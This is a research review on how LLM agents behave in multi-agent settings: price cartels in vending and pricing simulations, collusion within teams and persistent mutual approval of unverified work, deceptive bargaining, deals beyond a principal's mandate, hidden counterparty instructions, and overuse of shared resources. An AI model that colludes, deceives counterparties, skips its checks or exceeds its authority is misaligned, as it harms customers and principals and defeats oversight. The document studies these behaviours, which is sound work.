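None of these agents could talk to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which some agents could. Between three and eight agents bought stock at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had agreed on explicit price floors.

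When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but it is weaker evidence than the price floors, because sellers with identical costs also match prices when they compete. The matching suggests collusion only if the shared price stayed well above the wholesale price of 10.

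In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year at the same location as its rivals. According to TechFeed, the agents can email, trade with and pay each other. They know that their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs each machine.

Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in a round against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude model. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 told one rival it was already coordinating with the GPT-5.2 agent. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still formed cartels, but less than earlier models. The decline did not continue with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels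 in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

Agents that collude do not always keep their agreements. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed in a vending simulation against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reports that it finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. An agent can evidently propose a price floor to keep its rivals' prices up while it undercuts them. The agents also know that the simulation ends after a year, so in theory the threat of retaliation cannot make them keep their agreements.

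Andon Labs instructs every agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its year-end bank balance. A human manager with the same orders would still break the law by fixing prices, but a model could reasonably take such wording as permission to be ruthless. The instruction cannot fully explain the collusion, because models that received it behaved differently. In the round with Fable 5, only one of three initiated collusion. The instruction may still make cartels more common than they would be under ordinary business instructions.

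### Simplified markets and recognisable tests

The price experiments by Fish, Keppo, Garra and Lee all use the same demand formula, mostly with the same settings, so the agreement between their results is weak evidence about other kinds of market. Production costs never change, and no new seller enters in the versions described here. Fish and colleagues did still find high prices when they made demand fluctuate at random, and when they gave one firm a better product. Collusive behaviour also appeared in quite different simulations, with Deshpande's quantity-setting firms and with the vending machines. The tendency to collude is therefore not limited to this demand formula, though the size of the price rise may depend on it.

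Field evidence about language models is still missing. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. As of January 2026, Keppo and colleagues considered such deployments too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

A model may also realise that it is in an experiment. It might then treat price-fixing as a fair move in a game, like bluffing in poker, and collude more readily than it would for a real firm. It might equally behave better because it expects to be watched. This concern is greatest for Vending-Bench Arena, which has a simulated year and AI rivals. Lee's prompt also refers to a game with rounds. Fish's instructions read more like ordinary work, since they ask the agent to help a user price a product, and prices rose there too.

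The agents' notes do not establish how they understood the situation. In Lee's experiment, "collude" or "collusion" appeared in more than a fifth of the notes from Claude and Gemini and a third of those from DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek agents described the outcome as tacit collusion even in markets where prices had settled near the competitive level. Asking a model in advance whether it will collude is no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no.

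## Can agents on one team collude against the task they share?

A price cartel obviously harms its customers. Agents on one team, such as a company's own coding agents, serve the same principal under the same instructions, and their collusion harms the task they share. Two of them might keep the tickets that suit them and leave a colleague with work it does badly, or approve each other's work without checking it. There is no competitive price to compare the result with, so an auditor has to work out how well the team would have done without collusion. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that agents meant to work separately also coordinated without permission in real laboratory runs in 2026.

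### Measuring the damage

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that supplies the missing benchmark. It models teamwork as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, a standard mathematical description of a group decision. Each agent controls certain choices, such as which ticket it takes. Scoring rules give points to combinations of choices, and the team's score F is the sum of those points. The problem is "distributed" because each agent makes only its own choices and knows only the rules that affect them, so the agents have to talk to find a good combination.

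A coalition is a group of two or more agents that coordinate. It is collusive if its choices cost the team at least some amount Δ:

F(best choices by everyone) − F(coalition's choices, others' normal choices) ≥ Δ

Language models may never find the best combination, so in practice the first term can be the score that the same team reaches without collusion. The definition also covers harm that doesn't affect how well the job is done. If two agents book a meeting at the ideal time but leak a colleague's calendar, the auditor can include a penalty for leaks in F.

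Suppose agents A, B and C divide three tickets, with the invented scores below. Two agents that take the same ticket lose 4 points each.

| | Build | Test | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| **B** | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The best allocation earns 19 points. If B and C privately agree to claim building and testing before A can, A is left with the review. B gains 2 points, C gains 1 and A loses 6, so the team's regret (its loss relative to the best allocation) is 3 points, or 16% of the best score.

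| Allocation | A | B | C | Team score | Regret | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Build, 9 | Test, 6 | Review, 4 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C collude | Review, 3 | Build, 8 | Test, 5 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| B blunders | Build, 9 | Review, 2 | Test, 5 | 16 | 3 | −1 |

The last column is based on each agent's regret, the number of points it could have gained by changing only its own choice. When B and C collude, A earns 3 points but could have earned 5, even after the penalty, by building alongside B, so its regret is 2. Neither B nor C could have gained by changing its own choice, so their regrets are 0. The coalition advantage is the average regret outside the coalition minus the average regret inside it, which here is 2 − 0 = 2.

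The last row involves no collusion. B takes a ticket it is bad at, and C takes the test. The team loses the same 3 points, so we can't use the drop in F to distinguish collusion from a mistake. We can use the coalition advantage, because B has hurt itself (its regret is 2, so the pair's average is 1). But two agents can also come out ahead by luck, so the measure needs comparison runs in which they had no chance to collude.

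### Adding a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues modelled their ticket setting on Jira, which software teams use to track work. Six agents with different skills, free hours and costs discuss who should do what, then claim tickets. In the hospital setting, agents for departments such as radiology and surgery schedule patients over a week. Moving a patient to another hospital takes four hours. A separate provisioner agent distributes supplies such as anaesthetics. The team earns points for getting patients through their treatment and loses points when supplies run out.

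To see whether agents collude unprompted, the researchers ran each ticket problem twice, once with only public messages and once with an added private channel between two agents picked at random. The researchers gave no hint that the pair should collude and presented the private channel in the same way as the public one. A language model then read the messages and rated the signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

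Across nineteen models, with ten pairs of runs each, the private channel raised the rating by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval included zero (−0.52 to 1.19). So the channel reliably changed what the agents wrote, but any effect on coalition advantage was too small or too variable to detect.

Even the change in the messages may be partly innocent. A 2 on the main rating scale means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and colleagues who settle their tickets in private will look more conspiratorial than those who do it in front of everyone. The model that rated the messages agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but people may also find coordination more suspicious when it is private.

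Ten runs are too few to establish an effect on actions for any single model. The researchers therefore ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because its first ten runs showed a large effect, so the figure probably overstates the true effect. Larger models tended to gain less from the channel than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage in every setting tested, even when told to collude.

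A coalition's power also depends on its members' jobs. When Nakamura and colleagues instructed agents in the hospital setting to favour each other or sabotage the work, coalitions that included the provisioner reliably succeeded because it controlled supplies that everyone needed, while coalitions of departments alone often failed. The researchers also had colluding agents try to persuade others by posing as organisers, presenting poor choices as helpful advice or trading favours, but these tactics did not consistently help. Across the 27 combinations of model, tactic and communication network in the ticket setting, the coalition's average regret fell in 13 and rose in 14.

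### Plans that agents do not carry out

In one ticket run, an agent built on Kimi K2 privately told its partner, without being prompted, that it would publicly claim a ticket a third agent had just taken, to make that agent switch to testing. "Our strategy is working perfectly," it wrote. Yet Kimi K2 coalitions gained little from such plans and left better tickets untaken, even when the researchers told them to collude and let them choose first. Nakamura and colleagues call this "collusion on paper" and attribute it to a lack of ability. This is less reassuring than if the agents had chosen to hold back, because a more capable agent might make the same plan work.

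An earlier round with six models also showed the opposite pattern, in which pairs of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents gained an advantage although their messages looked harmless. An auditor who read only the messages would have accused the Kimi agents and cleared the GPT and Gemini agents, while one who looked only at the scores would have done the reverse. However, there were so few runs that chance could explain much of the difference in scores.

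Private messages can still affect the outcome. In another test, the researchers told pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents to collude. They then added a monitor that read the private channel and posted any plotting it found there to the public board. The pairs' average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4.

How well what agents say predicts what they do also depends on who they are saying it to. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents write a private plan, announce a choice to the group and then act. Each agent had its own payoff, so the groups were not teams in the sense used here. One game was the diner's dilemma, in which everyone splits the bill equally and so is tempted to order the expensive meal. Agents built on GPT-5.2 broke their announcements 97% of the time by ordering the expensive meal. Llama 4 Maverick agents broke theirs 98% of the time, but they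 did so by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, which left the group better off.

In both cases, the agents had already planned more than 96% of their broken announcements in private. The private plans in this game predicted actions better than Kimi's did, perhaps because an agent can order a different meal on its own, while pushing a colleague off a ticket depends on how the colleague reacts. But in a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss for everyone's benefit, private plans predicted only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements.

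### A rule that nobody can follow

Collusion is easier when it only requires two agents to approve each other's work. Shi, Zhang and Yang designed such a task for *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026). They found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models, according to Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), which used their task to study what happens once collusion has begun.

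In each episode, two agents, Alice and Bob, check different pieces of code for bugs. They then exchange evidence and accept or reject each other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only based on its partner's complete log, which is 2,000 to 24,000 characters long. But each agent can send only two messages of up to 200 characters, so neither can share its complete log, and both must reject to follow the rules.

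The reward conflicts with the rule. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the true quality of the work, so if both did their checks correctly, each earns 20 points if both accept and nothing if both reject. Some pairs openly agree to accept summaries, while in others one agent privately relaxes the rule. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

"Collusion" is a strong word for this. The instructions do put the rule first, since they tell agents to maximise reward while complying with it, and the pair defeats a safeguard that its principal wanted. But the agents did not become generally dishonest. In a small follow-up with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked colluding agents whether the full log had arrived, and a truthful "no" took 10 points from their partner. None of the 60 answers was a lie. When Bob admitted that his work might be wrong and asked Alice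 to accept it anyway, she did so in 2 of 27 cases. Cahyono treats the initial shortcut as a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule and its persistence as the problem.

### What ends it and what does not

For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 histories at the point where two agents had accepted each other's work for the second time. He then resumed every history several times, changing one thing each time. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted each other's work.

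| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with the violation named | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
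| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the behaviour, but collusion continued after the reward stopped. One DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It apparently took accepting summaries to be the protocol.

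These rates probably overstate how persistent collusion is in general. Cahyono continued the experiment only with pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop more easily. Persistence also depends on the task. When GPT-6-Luna agents answered database questions instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 of 25 episodes.

The zeros for replacing one agent are also misleading. After the reward stopped, the newcomer always rejected, so the pair could not collude. But the agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. These agents had learned that a summary is good enough, whoever sends it, whereas Calvano's pricing programs had each adapted to a particular rival.

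If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept as well. With one experienced colluder in the pair, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 for two fresh agents. Fresh DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, so an experienced partner could not speed them up. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

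Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion every time, but deleting only part of them often did not. After the reward stopped, removing the past chat ended collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents, cut it to 45% with Gemini and left it at 100% with DeepSeek. In a small test, Cahyono let GPT-6-Luna agents remember only their last five episodes. Collusion gradually stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, although the agents could still remember colluding without a reward. An operator who resets a team therefore has to find every record of the period when the shortcut was rewarded.

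Cahyono also repaired the rule by lifting the character limit, so that agents could send complete logs. He then planted faults in Bob's work. Former colluders accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none with DeepSeek and 2 with Gemini, while agents with wiped memories never accepted it. This repair does not need a monitor to catch the agents first, but the operator must notice that the rule is impossible to follow. Because the test covers only faulty work, it does not establish whether former colluders would resume insisting on the complete log when a summary looked fine.

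## What happens when agents negotiate deals and divide capacity?

Agents on one team should be working toward the same result. When agents negotiate for different principals, each principal gains if the other pays more or receives less, but both usually lose if the talks fail.

### One sale

Suppose a seller's agent may accept 40 or more for a used bicycle, and a buyer's agent may pay up to 70. These limits are reservation prices, the points beyond which each principal would rather have no deal. Any price between 40 and 70 benefits both sides. The gap of 30 is the surplus, and the price determines how the two sides split it.

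| Outcome | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at 45 | 5 | 25 |
| Sale at 55 | 15 | 15 |
| Sale at 68 | 28 | 2 |
| Sale at 75 | 35 | −5 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 |

A common benchmark, the Nash bargaining solution, is the price that maximizes the product of the buyer's and seller's gains. Here that price is 55, which gives 15 × 15 = 225, while a price of 45 gives only 5 × 25 = 125.

By agreeing to the sale at 75, the buyer's agent left its principal worse off than with no deal. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, counts even offering such terms as a critical violation.

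Each side usually knows only its own limit, so both have a reason to misstate theirs. If the seller claims a minimum of 60 and the buyer believes it, the seller gets at least 20 of the 30. But if the buyer also claims a maximum of 50, no price fits both claims, and the sale fails unless one of them backs down. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) cites a 1983 proof by Myerson and Satterthwaite that when both limits are private, no voluntary scheme that makes honesty worthwhile can guarantee that every beneficial sale happens.

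### Stronger agents and better prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI agents bargain over real goods on people's behalf. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one they already owned. The employees then swapped the goods in person.

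Anthropic ran three other versions of the market with the same people and goods. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was only $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

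The employees hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. Their average fairness ratings were 4.05 for Opus agents' deals and 4.06 for Haiku agents', on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Someone who gets $12 for an old lamp has little reason to call the deal unfair, even if a better agent could have got $15.

In the survey, 28 people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred what Opus had traded for them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. With so few people, even a split of 19 to 9 could plausibly be chance, so a moderate preference for the results of Opus, the stronger agent, is still possible.

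The price gap is better supported, because Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same people and items across runs. Even a small sample can therefore show that the choice of model mattered in this market. The gap might be larger or smaller among strangers, or among firms that try to exploit weak agents, because the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and some asked their agents to be nice. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) cites a second Anthropic pilot in which model quality also affected prices.

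Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named higher asking prices. After adjusting for that, the researchers found a difference of only about $1, which could be due to chance.

### A tournament between prompts

Instructions mattered more in a much larger experiment. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write prompts for negotiating agents. Each agent faced every other, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is long out of date.

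In one contest, the agents haggled over the price of a chair. In two others, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate. The latter two covered several issues, so an agent could concede an issue that mattered little to its side in return for one that mattered more.

The researchers had a language model score how much each prompt emphasised warmth, then compared the scores with the results. Warm agents reached more deals but gained less from each one. In the negotiations with several issues, they still gained more overall. The bicycle sale shows how this can happen. A seller that always closes at 50 gains 10 each time, while one that holds out for 65 and closes a third of the time gains about 8 on average. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they reached.

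Warmth may not have caused all of this, because the researchers did not assign it at random and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. Still, the tournament's results are compatible with Project Deal's. Tournament participants could refine their prompts for days, while Anthropic's employees gave their instructions in interviews of under ten minutes. Every tournament agent also used the same model, so only the prompts could give one agent an advantage over another.

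### The first offer to arrive

An agent that never compares offers gains little from bargaining skill. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, and a purchase that lacks either is worth nothing to them. The customer's agent searches a directory, questions the businesses' agents, receives proposals and pays for one.

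When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. When the list of search results grew from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

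Agents also tended to accept whichever proposal came first, picking the first 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only about 4.5 times (60% against 13%) when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. Taking the first acceptable offer does a customer no harm if the later ones are no better, but when agents reliably do this, a business gains more from replying faster than from lowering its price.

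These results date from 2025, and the closest newer test examines the order in which options are listed rather than the order in which proposals arrive. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between hotels and saw each set of options in two orders. Five small models chose the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, while the other 23 mostly based their choices on the hotels themselves. Because the models saw all their options at once, the test could not show whether they would stop looking early, so newer models may still favour the first proposal to arrive.

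Kireyev also found that models given the same choices made very different purchases. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, and the small model Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even models in the same family differed. GPT-5.4 acted as if one extra point in a hotel's review score were worth $107, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the family, acted as if it were worth $500. A traveller who doesn't say how much quality is worth leaves that decision to the model.

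### Two services on one mobile network

Agents can also bargain over capacity. Operators can split a mobile network into slices, which are virtual networks that share equipment but offer different guarantees. *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a broadband slice that must keep delays under 50 milliseconds and an urgent slice that must keep them under 10. The two slices share radio bandwidth and computing power.

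Each slice's agent proposes how much of both resources it should get. Before making a proposal, it tests it in a private simulation, which predicts a range of delays because radio conditions fluctuate. If either agent is dissatisfied, or the proposals add up to more than the network has, both revise them, for up to five rounds. The agents also try to save energy by taking no more than they need. A small language model suggests a target in each round, and a conventional control program makes the fine adjustments.

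An agent that checks only the average delay can agree to too little capacity. Suppose 95 of 100 predicted delays are 6 milliseconds and five are 20. The average is 6.7 milliseconds, well under the urgent slice's limit, but one message in twenty would arrive late. The researchers' alternative is conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst cases. Here the worst 5% average 20 milliseconds, which is over the limit, so the agent would ask for more capacity.

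In 200 trials, the urgent slice broke its guarantee 11 times when the agents reasoned from averages and never when they considered the worst cases. But the agents saved less energy when they considered the worst cases, mostly between 2% and 15%, compared with 26% to 30% when they reasoned from averages.

The comparison probably overstates the value of worst-case reasoning. The average-based agent treated any average delay below 9.5 milliseconds as wasteful, so it aimed just under the limit of 10. Besides using worst-case reasoning, the safer agent aimed for 8 milliseconds instead of 10 and was slower to give up spare capacity, and either change would reduce failures. Even with zero failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate could be about 1.5%, whereas providers of such services promise to be on time in 99.999% of cases.

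*Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents stay too close to their first offer, a bias known as anchoring. Agents that always opened with a cautious request reserved more capacity than they needed. The researchers instead drew each opening at random, most often from slightly below the slice's estimated need. In 200 trials, the network saved up to 25% of its energy and the urgent slice still met its limit. But the random openings were lower on the whole than the fixed ones, and the researchers did not test a fixed low opening, so the saving may come mostly from asking for less at the start, not from the randomness.

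Agents can also put too much weight on their most recent deals. Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks*, gave agents a shared memory that highlights past failures. Delays were a fifth as long and energy savings roughly 40% higher than with agents that had no memory, so an ordinary memory might have provided much of that benefit.

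### Direct bargaining, a mediator or a formula

Two agents that share equipment don't have to settle everything between themselves. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, April 2026) compared three ways of reaching agreement on a simulated power grid. Two agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared control of diesel generators and batteries. For the evening hour the researchers chose, the cost agent's plan was to run the generators and discharge the batteries, while the reserve agent's plan was to keep the generators off and charge the batteries.

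In direct bargaining, the agents exchanged offers and counter-offers. In mediation, a third agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises. In the fixed procedure, a formula calculated each compromise as a weighted average of the two proposals:

weight = distance of the agent's opening proposal from the last compromise / distance of its current proposal from the last compromise

An agent that has halved its distance gets a weight of 2, while one that has not moved gets 1, so the next compromise is twice as close to the agent that moved. The formula rewards flexibility, but it also rewards agents that exaggerate their opening position, because returning to their real position counts as a concession. The trials did not test this weakness because the researchers told the agents to open with what was truly best for them.

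The table shows average results over 20 trials of each method. A score of 1 is the best possible outcome for that agent and 0 is the worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bargaining | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct bargaining wasted the least, and its outcomes were on the Pareto frontier. But they varied widely from trial to trial and often favoured one side. This doesn't show in the averages because trials that favoured the cost agent partly offset those that favoured the reserve agent.

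Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure makes outcomes more consistent and fairer but less efficient. The fairness claim fits poorly with the mediator results, where the two agents' averages were furthest apart.

In one trial of the fixed procedure, the agents failed to agree within ten rounds. The reserve agent yielded less and less as the compromise approached the point where the batteries would start to discharge. The formula's last compromise still took effect, which is an advantage on a power grid because someone has to set the equipment whether or not the agents agree. All the trials concerned the same hour and the same dispute, so the methods could rank differently in other cases.

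### Deceptive claims

Agents that bargain in words can also mislead each other. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain with copies of themselves over cheap groceries. In each round, both sides named a price and sent a message. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, the item sold at the midpoint of the two. In some trials, one agent knew both reservation prices (the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept), while the other knew only its own and a range for its counterpart's.

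A language model rated the informed agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one trial where neither side knew the other's limit, an Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one, for an item worth only a few dollars. A second judge model classed more statements as outright lies but, like the first, rated Opus 4.7 the least honest overall.

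The deception was not profitable. The uninformed side took between 58% and 70% of the surplus, although in theory the better-informed side should capture most of it. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, and informed agents conceded too readily. In the bicycle sale, for example, a buyer that knows the seller will accept 40 might open at 45. A buyer that knows only that the seller's minimum lies between 20 and 50 might open at 25 and end up paying less, even after several concessions.

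When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's trials, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half and the uninformed seller's barely changed, so the offers mattered more than the messages. False claims rarely prevented a sale, since the agents reached a deal in at least 97% of trials. But the researchers had set the limits so that some price would always benefit both agents, and the agents knew this. Bluffing is riskier when an agent can't tell whether any deal is possible.

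*Evolving Deception* (2026) tested agents in bidding contests and found that they deceived by default. When explicitly permitted to deceive, GPT-5 made more false claims in single-round contests but did not win more often.

Training an agent for profit makes the problem worse. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding it only for its own gains from trade. As a seller, it got much higher prices, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points, although nothing in the reward favoured deception. One version pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer agreed to deals that lost it money. When the researchers trained one model to play both sides, it closed fewer deals against itself, and the total gain shrank by up to 14% of the surplus. A firm may profit from training its agent this way, but if every firm does so, they can all be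 left with a smaller total to divide.

### Deals the principal never authorised

An agent can reach a good price honestly and still exceed its authority. Suppose the bicycle's buyer tells the agent to accept any price up to 60, to ask first between 60 and 70, and never to pay more than 70. If the agent buys at 65 without asking, the deal is unauthorised, even though the buyer gains 5. If the buyer lowers the limit to 62 during the talks and the agent then agrees to 66, it has followed outdated instructions. A benchmark that counts only completed deals would record both as successes. The seller may be unable to tell that the agent lacked authority, and the law determines whether the buyer must honour the deal.

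Liu built a test around such mandates, with scenarios ranging from refunds and medical bills to private sales. A simulated principal answers the agent's questions and, in 30% of scenarios, tightens the limit on the third turn. In 10% of scenarios, no acceptable deal exists, so the agent should walk away.

Across 17 open-weight models, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty to the principal, and the rate for individual models ranged from 18% to 96%. These breaches included leaks of private information as well as unauthorised deals. Depending on the model, agents accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. Sometimes the counterparty caused the breach by hiding an instruction in its message, such as an order to accept. Models followed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them.

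Agents also revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. To measure the potential loss, Liu ran a simple scripted agent that normally captured 70% of the available surplus. When the agent added one sentence stating its limit, it captured none, because the test's counterparty then offers exactly that limit and refuses to move. The grocery experiment suggests that language-model counterparties often bargain less aggressively, but they can also exploit a disclosure. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers' agents readily revealed their budgets when sellers asked, despite instructions to do so only if strictly necessary, and often then paid more than the retail price.

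The mandates were possible to follow. A careful scripted agent that asked for approval before accepting anything in the range that required it got the right outcome without a breach in 92% of scenarios, compared with 75% for the best language model, though its rules drew on knowledge of how Liu had built the scenarios. Liu tested extra safeguards on one language model, and neither additional instructions nor a check written in code raised its rate substantially. Because Liu tested only open-weight models and turned their reasoning off or down, the strongest current agents may do better.

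## Do groups of agents exhaust or waste what they share?

Agents that bargain over capacity, like the two network slices, know whom they are dealing with, but many agents share a resource without negotiating, and each takes what it needs. A common-pool resource is a limited stock or capacity that many can draw on, where each unit taken leaves less for the others. Reid and colleagues give the examples of prepaid credit for a web service, water in a reservoir and capacity on a transmission line.

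A fish stock renews itself only if its users leave enough fish, so a group can destroy it by taking too much. A transmission line offers the same capacity every hour, regardless of earlier use, but its users can still ask for more than it can carry or leave part of it idle.

### A lake that refills itself

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of whether agents exhaust a shared resource. In this simulation, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and each decides how much to catch every month. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good.

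If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the group can keep fishing at this rate indefinitely. If each tries to catch 15, only 25 tons remain and double to 50. The agents catch all 50 in the second month, leaving no fish.

| Catch each agent aims for | Stock at the start of each month | Each agent's total over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 ... | 120 tons |
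| 11 tons | 100, 90, 70, 30, 0 | 39 tons |
| 15 tons | 100, 50, 0 | 25 tons |
| 20 tons | 100, 0 | 20 tons |

If each agent catches one extra ton a month, the lake is empty in the fourth month. But one agent can gain by overfishing if the others help make up for it. Suppose it catches 15 tons while the other four catch 10 each. The lake then recovers only to 90 tons, and all five agents have to limit themselves to 8 tons each the next month to bring it back to 100. The greedy agent gains 5 tons and then gives up 2, while each of the others just loses 2. The temptation is the same as with the shared quota of web-service calls, but here overuse also shrinks what there is to share.

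Piatti and colleagues ran the simulation with five copies of one model at a time. The agents chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had taken and could discuss it. Two other settings, a pasture and a river that factories pollute, were mathematically equivalent to the lake. The best of the fifteen models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%. Most of the others never managed it, and several always exhausted the resource in the first month.

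Those models are long out of date, but two of the findings are still useful. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. The agents also preserved the resource for longer when the researchers reminded them that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues present the reminder as a form of moral reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also stated the sustainable amount, so the agents didn't have to calculate it.

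A repetition of the fishery test fits the arithmetic explanation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that large models could sustain the lake with or without the reminder, while smaller ones failed without it. The study ran each of these set-ups only three times. In mixed groups, the stronger DeepSeek-V3 could also lead the weaker GPT-4o-mini to take less.

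### Newer models in the fishery

More recent models still empty the lake. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the game. Each agent needs 7 tons per round, draws on its savings if it catches less, and drops out for good once its savings can't cover the shortfall. A full lake can supply 50 tons per round, and the five agents need only 35.

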